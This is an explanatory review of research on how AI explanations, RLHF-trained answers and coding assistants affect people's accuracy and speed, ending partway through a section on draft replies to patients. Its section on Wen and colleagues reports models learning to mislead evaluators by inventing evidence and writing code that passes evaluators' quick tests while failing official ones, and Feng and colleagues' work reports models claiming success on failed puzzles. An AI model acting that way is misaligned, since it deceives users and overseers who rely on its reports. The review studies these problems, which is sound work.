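Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, because people who saw them accepted more answers overall and still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Their figures are more favorable to traces than this suggests. With a trace, people accepted many more right answers than without one and almost the same number of wrong ones, which is what an informative text should achieve. The description fits one-sided explanations a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points with them. Palod and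 colleagues also write that traces and explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest when people saw only the answer.

Readers who saw arguments for and against the answer had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest mistakes. These arguments could be up to 500 words long, twice the limit for the one-sided explanation, so a longer text can also make readers more cautious. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a difference of 7 points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Readers were equally accurate overall with the two-sided arguments and with the traces.

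Participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanation, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered, and least often for the trace. Those who called a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly, while those who called it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because it had already convinced them. If so, a company collecting this rating would learn mainly whether users believed the answer. With the two-sided arguments, by contrast, people judged more answers correctly when they found the text helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

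### Doctors and the public

Readers who know the subject might get more from an explanation, because they can check it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The public judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole, while the doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Some participants in each group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Two further versions used heat maps and similar images.

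The doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI. A bare prediction raised this by 25.8 points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), but the uncertainty range runs from the explanation being about 21 points worse to 4 points better, so the result doesn't show that they are equally good. Written explanations did help doctors know when to be confident. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

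Wrong predictions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. A simpler explanation may be that the doctors started at 11.5% accuracy and so had few correct answers to lose. In the same task, 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

Wrong AI predictions posed a greater risk to the public. When the AI was right, a prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and one with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively. In an interview with Zewe for *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggested that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form their opinion.

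Explanations can help specialists, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short histories. Those who read a step-by-step argument from GPT-4 scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a brief diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses with reasons gave no significant benefit, although it was slightly longer than the step-by-step argument (209 words against 189). Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument, but followed a wrong first suggestion on the list 63% to 80% of the time.

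The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the best one, step-by-step reasoning. Part of that format's advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it answered briefly and 65% with its first suggestion on the list. An advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences in accuracy, but not when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

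### Why the net effect depends on the model's accuracy

An explanation that makes people accept more of everything can do good or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *u* the number of points an explanation adds to readers' accuracy when the AI is right, and *v* the number it takes away when the AI is wrong. Then:

change in readers' accuracy = a × u − (1 − a) × v

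Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question. If the AI is right 80% of the time, readers' accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If the AI is right 30% of the time, their accuracy falls by 4 points. In general, if an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by *u* points and of wrong answers by *v* points, the gain and loss balance when the AI's accuracy *a* equals *v* / (*u* + *v*), which is 50% here.

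The formula reproduces the public's results in the skin experiment. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs, so the explanation should have produced a net gain of 2.9 points, which is what Xu and colleagues measured. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the net effect would have been a loss of 2 points.

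The same calculation gives a rough break-even accuracy for the other comparisons. The first format named in each row leads to better decisions when accuracy is above that level.

| Task | Comparison | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd facts | Explanation v. bare answer | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Odd facts | Explanation v. sources | 4.8 | 14.6 | 75% |
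| Skin photographs (public) | Explanation v. bare prediction | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |
| Wikipedia claims | Explanation v. paragraphs | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Wikipedia claims | One-sided v. two-sided | 14 | 21 | 60% |
| Exam problems | One-sided v. two-sided | 6.3 | 11.1 | 64% |

These thresholds come from small differences and could be off by a wide margin, but they affect how to interpret the experiments. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both used an AI that was wrong half the time, which favours sources and two-sided arguments. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have been correct 72% of the time with an explanation alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. The format with the highest ratings would then also have been the most useful.

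Users who kept noticing mistakes would probably become warier, so the calculation is less reliable for an AI that is often wrong. An assistant's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether it is right on a particular question. A model that is right 90% of the time may be right far less often on an obscure point of law, and its explanation may sound just as convincing.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. If being misled about a skin photograph is five times as bad as missing out on a correct prediction, the break-even accuracy for the public rises from 58% to 87%. The AI in that experiment was 83% accurate, so its written explanations would have done more harm than good.

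## Models trained for approval: more convincing without being more correct

In the experiments described so far, researchers designed the long, detailed or well-sourced answers themselves and then measured how people judged them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tested the effect of RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each answer, and compared the judgements with the correct answers.

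### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

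The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments from an earlier experiment and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code, so they imitated the way people check it. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

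Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments. They could read the full passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers had tried out a larger pool and dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

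### Approval and correctness

*Approval* is the share of answers that evaluators considered correct. Their *error rate* is the share of judgements that were wrong in either direction. The *false positive rate* covers only wrong answers:

false positive rate = wrong answers judged correct / all wrong answers

Wen and colleagues calculated it on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compared the two versions on the same questions.

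| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that with the reward from Arena votes, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. In the other two set-ups, correctness barely changed. When the model had been trained on judged arguments, readers judging its answers did worse than chance.

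These figures also show where the extra approval came from. Every approved answer is either right or wrong, and every error is either an approved wrong answer or a rejected right one. It follows that:

change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in errors − change in correctness) / 2

For the Arena reward, this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. For the reward from judged arguments, if correctness did not change, people approved about 11 points more wrong answers and about 5 points fewer right ones.

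Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors with the trained model. The programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), which isn't surprising with ten evaluators. The scoring may inflate the effect a little. An evaluator who gave an answer a 50% chance of being correct was counted as rejecting it, so some of the rise in approval could come from unsure people becoming mildly convinced. On the reading questions, though, people also said they were certain of more wrong answers than before.

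### How the answers changed

Both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began an argument by defending one option and ended it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their mistakes in reasoning subtler. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often recognized wrong explanations by their contradictions. Training seems to have removed that clue here without correcting the errors.

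If anything, the programs became less polished. Incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

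This study is not direct evidence about length, because Wen and colleagues did not vary it. They based their description of the arguments on reading examples and evaluators' comments, not on counting words or scoring polish, though they did measure the structure of the programs. In both tasks, training favoured output that got past a quick check. An argument had to be coherent and appear to have evidence, and a program had to work on simple inputs.

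The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who chose between models by approval alone could have rejected the more accurate one.

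### The dispute over the training

Other researchers have cited these results as evidence of what ordinary preference training does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how flawed rewards change a model's behaviour, calls them a "powerful, real-world demonstration". But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training was very different from ordinary preference training.

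Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model was not given the passage when it scored answers during training, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The code also cut the passage given to the assistant to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The assistant was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after, no better than guessing between two options. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

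The researchers then fixed the set-up that used Arena votes. They gave the assistant and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model and prompts but kept the old limits on access to the passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the models read the full passage.

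Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that only the richest companies can afford to train on long texts. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That is reasonable to study, and many real raters are in that position, but it doesn't explain why the assistant should also be missing the passage. A reader of the paper would have had trouble noticing either restriction, although an appendix lists the inputs to both the reward model and the assistant without the passage.

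The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people with the whole passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. It does weaken the case that the same happens with RLHF as companies practise it, because an assistant that can't find the right answer can gain little except by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes also became more convincing. If they did, and the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

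The programming result holds up best of the three. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the experiment rewarded passing a pair of easy tests, so it doesn't involve preference ratings.

### More time, better tools and larger models

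A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three. People with no time limit had produced the answer key, so more time would probably have helped a good deal on the reading task. Wen and colleagues did not test this, or compare more and less capable evaluators. Their time limits are long compared with everyday ratings, which they say often take a minute or so, but someone with money or health at stake may spend longer checking an answer.

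Tools help if they check the right thing. The programmers still made more errors even though they could run the code, while the official tests would have exposed every wrong program. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code (an AUC of 0.993), but little better than chance on the model in this study. Appearances can mislead AI graders too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated marking of university mathematics, found that AI graders rewarded proofs with authoritative formatting and a plausible structure despite catastrophic logical flaws.

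Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards. A current assistant would get most of these reading questions right, so there would be fewer errors for the same training to make convincing. The concern now applies mainly to harder problems, where the assistant still makes mistakes and the evaluator is less able to find them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments on political persuasion with 76,977 people and 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training after the initial learning from text raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. Some of the models were trained specifically to persuade,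 which is a different target from a user's approval, so the results don't show how far ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. In the paper's Marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. These measures of the text don't show how much worse off a reader would be. A later section covers purchases, where researchers have compared satisfaction to the buyer's actual gain.

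### Training on answers a program can check

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. Since no person rates these answers, this training doesn't reward models for impressing a rater, but people may still find the answers hard to follow.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each one in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors judged the model's original solutions reliably, but they were slower and less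 accurate with solutions from later in its training. So answers can become long and hard to check even when the reward doesn't depend on human preferences.

As a remedy, the team trained a much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that the small model also rated as likely to be right. They also trained the large model to write wrong solutions that the small model would mistake for correct ones, then trained the small model on those solutions. After several rounds, contractors could judge the large model's honest solutions as well as they had at the start, and it solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained on correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the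 problem and a second rewrite the solution to make it easy to check, without changing the answer.

A reward for correctness also doesn't specify how a model should behave when it fails. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small model that already admitted about two thirds of its failures, and trained it 20 separate times with a reward only for solving the puzzle. The trained models were similarly capable, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

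On average, the training hardly changed how often models admitted failure, so it did not teach them to hide their failures as a reward for approval might. Whether a particular run produced a model that admitted failure depended largely on chance, and even tiny rounding differences in the computation could change the outcome. When a model didn't admit a failure, it either stopped without comment or presented the wrong result as correct. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures in the small models and 2% to 59% across 19 runs of a larger one. Feng and colleagues made the runs more alike by penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

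## Programming help: preferred answers and time to finish

Programmers can test an answer by running it, and researchers can time the work. This makes programming a good field for comparing the help people like with the help that gets work done, although the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues approved many faulty programs after running them. Two of the studies below provide evidence about long answers, but neither isolates the effect of length. The others compare only how people feel about an AI tool with how much time it saves.

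### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow in 2023

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the accepted human ones. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human ones 214.

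ChatGPT's most common error was misunderstanding the question. When one person asked about the differences between public, private and protected code in Java, it replied with long definitions of general concepts that did little to explain the differences. ChatGPT's answers to the site's most popular questions contained unneeded material more often than its answers to the least popular ones (84% compared with 72%), but they contained errors less often (45% compared with 58%).

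The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge pairs of answers without telling them which was ChatGPT's. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five of eight questions. They could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21), usefulness (4.21 against 3.42) and conciseness (4.16 against 3.69), and rated the two about equally for comprehensiveness. So people generally preferred the better answers, and they didn't favour the source that tended to write more. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations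 had made them believe it. Four said they preferred its polite, well-structured language, and one said "it feels like it's trying to teach me something".

When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. The researchers had included five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With so few choices, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the 77% figure suggests that participants weren't choosing ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

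The sample is very small, with only 56 pairs of ratings, so the 35% figure represents about 20 choices. Participants also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so their opinion of ChatGPT may have influenced their choice. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so the 52% error rate describes AI answers in 2023, not those from the assistants people use now.

### Accepted suggestions and time per task

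Kabir and colleagues measured whether people judged answers correctly, but nobody had to build anything with the answers. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, four fifths of them computer science students, 35 minutes to finish as many short programming tasks as they could. The tasks included solving puzzles, reshaping data tables, and completing or changing existing code. A task counted as finished once the program passed hidden tests.

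The researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI or with one of three models: Meta's CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, or GPT-3.5. Some used the model as autocomplete, which suggested code in grey whenever they stopped typing for two seconds. They could press Tab to accept it. Others asked questions in a chat window and could copy code from the replies. The models had no access to the task description, so people had to explain what they wanted.

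| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating afterwards (1–10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.04); for CodeLlama-34b, the p-value was 0.12. No model significantly changed how many tasks people finished.

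People seem to have saved more time with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, yet they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. People using the chat versions finished tasks 22.8% faster with the 34b model than with the 7b one, a significant difference (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The acceptance rates, 5% for the 34b model and 9% for the 7b one, come from different people, who used autocomplete, and don't differ significantly (p = 0.19). The chat users copied almost as much from one model as from the other.

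The only clearly significant difference in acceptance is between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 (p < 0.001). GPT-3.5 had the higher acceptance and saved slightly more time. It also came first on every row of the table. A company choosing among these three models by acceptance, copying or ratings would have picked the one that saved the most time, but would have ranked the other two in the wrong order.

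Acceptance and copying also differ from ratings because they measure *revealed behaviour*, which is what a programmer did with a suggestion rather than what they thought of it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it displayed as normal code, then delete it. They may also reject one by accident if they keep typing. Someone who reads a chat reply, sees how to solve the problem and types their own version has been helped without copying anything.

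Mozannar and colleagues looked beyond initial acceptance by checking whether accepted code was still in the program, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. More of the code from CodeLlama-34b remained than from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the time savings. People were also three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it, so acceptance depends partly on whether a suggestion interrupts them.

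Participants' comments help explain why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Among autocomplete users who suggested improvements, 54% complained that it ignored the context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, while the other two models took about five. This delay annoyed people but had no significant effect on their performance, so the ratings here may reflect a real problem that mattered little for the result.

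The comparison between chat and autocomplete gives better evidence of a gap between liking and speed. Participants rated chat significantly more helpful (p < 0.001), although they performed about equally well with either. The researchers also added a group that used GPT-4o in chat. GPT-4o got the highest rating of all, 6.9, but its users were not significantly faster than those with GPT-3.5. This comparison is weaker because the GPT-4o group joined later and was not randomly assigned.

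The study's evidence on length is mostly user complaints. Chat users said that reading large blocks of text took time, and one asked the developers to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only" unless the user wanted more. Autocomplete users called long suggestions overwhelming, but they also disliked ones that broke off halfway through a function. The researchers randomly varied the maximum length of autocomplete suggestions between 10 and 120 tokens, but they report no comparison of short suggestions with long ones. They have published the data, so others could make that comparison.

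### Feeling faster while working slower

The people in RealHumanEval did small, unfamiliar tasks, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced developers working on software they knew well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large, publicly available software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI for each task.

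The trial took place between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also decide not to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The researchers measured:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
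| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain.

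The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with how long the jobs took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how much difference AI made. That difference is hard to notice because a developer does each job only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They were also idle slightly more of the time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code it wrote. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again without it.

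Several objections to the result don't hold up well. Developers reported their own working times, but when the researchers used the length of the screen recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, almost the same as the 24% they got from reported times on the same jobs. By chance, the jobs with AI were also slightly harder. In the raw averages they took 34% longer, and the figure of 19% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how long each developer had expected the job to take:

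log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here *b* measures how AI affects the time taken on jobs that were expected to take equally long. For example, a value of 0.17 means about 19% more time, because exp(0.17) is about 1.19.

Developers may have done more work on each job when they had AI, and this objection is harder to dismiss. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a job was forecast to take, though this could be chance (p = 0.16), and more code doesn't always mean a better program. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their jobs were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

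The setting also favoured working without AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew unwritten facts about them that weren't available to the assistant. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of job they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

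This trial is strong evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether AI saves them time, even after using it for hours. It isn't evidence about answer length, which the researchers didn't vary, or about preferences between answers, because the developers were estimating the overall effect of working with AI.

### What has changed since early 2025

The 19% slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this experiment ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, AI cut the time per job by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new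 recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither estimate rules out a slowdown, but both are probably too pessimistic about AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others couldn't say how long a job had taken because they worked on something else while running AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It now thinks developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

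Some of this selection may have affected the first trial too. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found it much harder to believe that the models released in the following months would have done so.

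Developers do seem to have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data from the second experiment and estimated an average speed-up of 6%, and 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations may therefore help them choose which jobs to give to AI, even if they misjudge how much time it will save.

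Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They found that coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of software didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

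The programmer who used the agent may be right that it saved them time, and rate it highly, even if it made extra work for a colleague who isn't asked for a rating. METR's first trial only partly avoided this problem, because it counted the time developers spent making changes after a review but not the time the reviewer spent.

The newest measurement, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster using one of the two. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't keep jobs they wanted AI for out of the study. But this was a pilot and had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared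 with working alone.

Programmers' own estimates are much higher than most of these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When they were asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects people use AI for extra jobs that are quick to do but not worth much, such as an elaborate display of data that a project doesn't need, in which case answers about speed would overstate the benefit.

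METR doubts even the answers about value. It examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions, and could see the finished work from two of them. It was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to correct for a common tendency to overestimate, or they may be overcorrecting. Tools have improved so much since early 2025 that we can't assume the error is still as large as it was then.

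### Satisfied users who save little time

People can also be satisfied with a tool without believing it saves them much time. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Of the 2,898 who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

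The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so either one explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied even though they estimated saving no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 others estimated saving over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

Both answers are self-reports, and the researchers couldn't reliably measure use directly for all the engineers. If these engineers overestimate their savings as METR's developers did, the true savings are even smaller. Satisfaction might match measured time more or less closely than it matches reported time. People who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves them, which would make the two answers agree more than they should. But the engineers could choose only from broad ranges such as "1–2 hours", which tend to weaken a correlation. The survey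 asked about the tool as a whole, so it doesn't show whether engineers prefer longer answers.

High satisfaction with a small time saving may reflect a real benefit that completion times don't measure, such as less tiring work. In interviews with 11 of the bank's developers, several said that Copilot let them solve problems without interrupting colleagues or searching through websites. One of METR's developers said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it ended, even though it had slowed them down on average.

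But the evidence for this is mixed. Another of METR's developers noticed no difference in effort, and one of the bank's developers described the extra thought needed to fit Copilot's imperfect output into a program. Mozannar and colleagues asked participants to rate how mentally demanding the session was, from 1 to 20. People without AI gave it 12.1 on average, and the averages for the seven groups with AI ranged from 10.9 to 14.5. The three groups that used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or CodeLlama-7b in chat, including the two that rated their assistant most helpful, averaged between 11.8 and 12.1.

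## Draft replies to patients: liked by raters, tested in clinics

Patients' messages to their doctors rose 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Doctors answer many of these messages after hours, and since 2023 some hospitals have had a language model draft the replies. Also in 2023, health professionals in a widely cited comparison preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies by a wide margin. Researchers have since timed doctors who were offered AI drafts, so we can compare the early ratings with what happened in clinics.

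### Rating replies from Reddit

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers. For each question, three health professionals from a team of five read the doctor's reply and ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, chose the better one and scored both.

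| | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Quality (1–5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied in 29 words that it sounded fine, that chemicals should be flushed out of the eye, and that Poison Control could help. ChatGPT wrote more than 200 words, and all three raters preferred its reply. Some of the extra text was useful because it explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and which symptoms needed medical attention.

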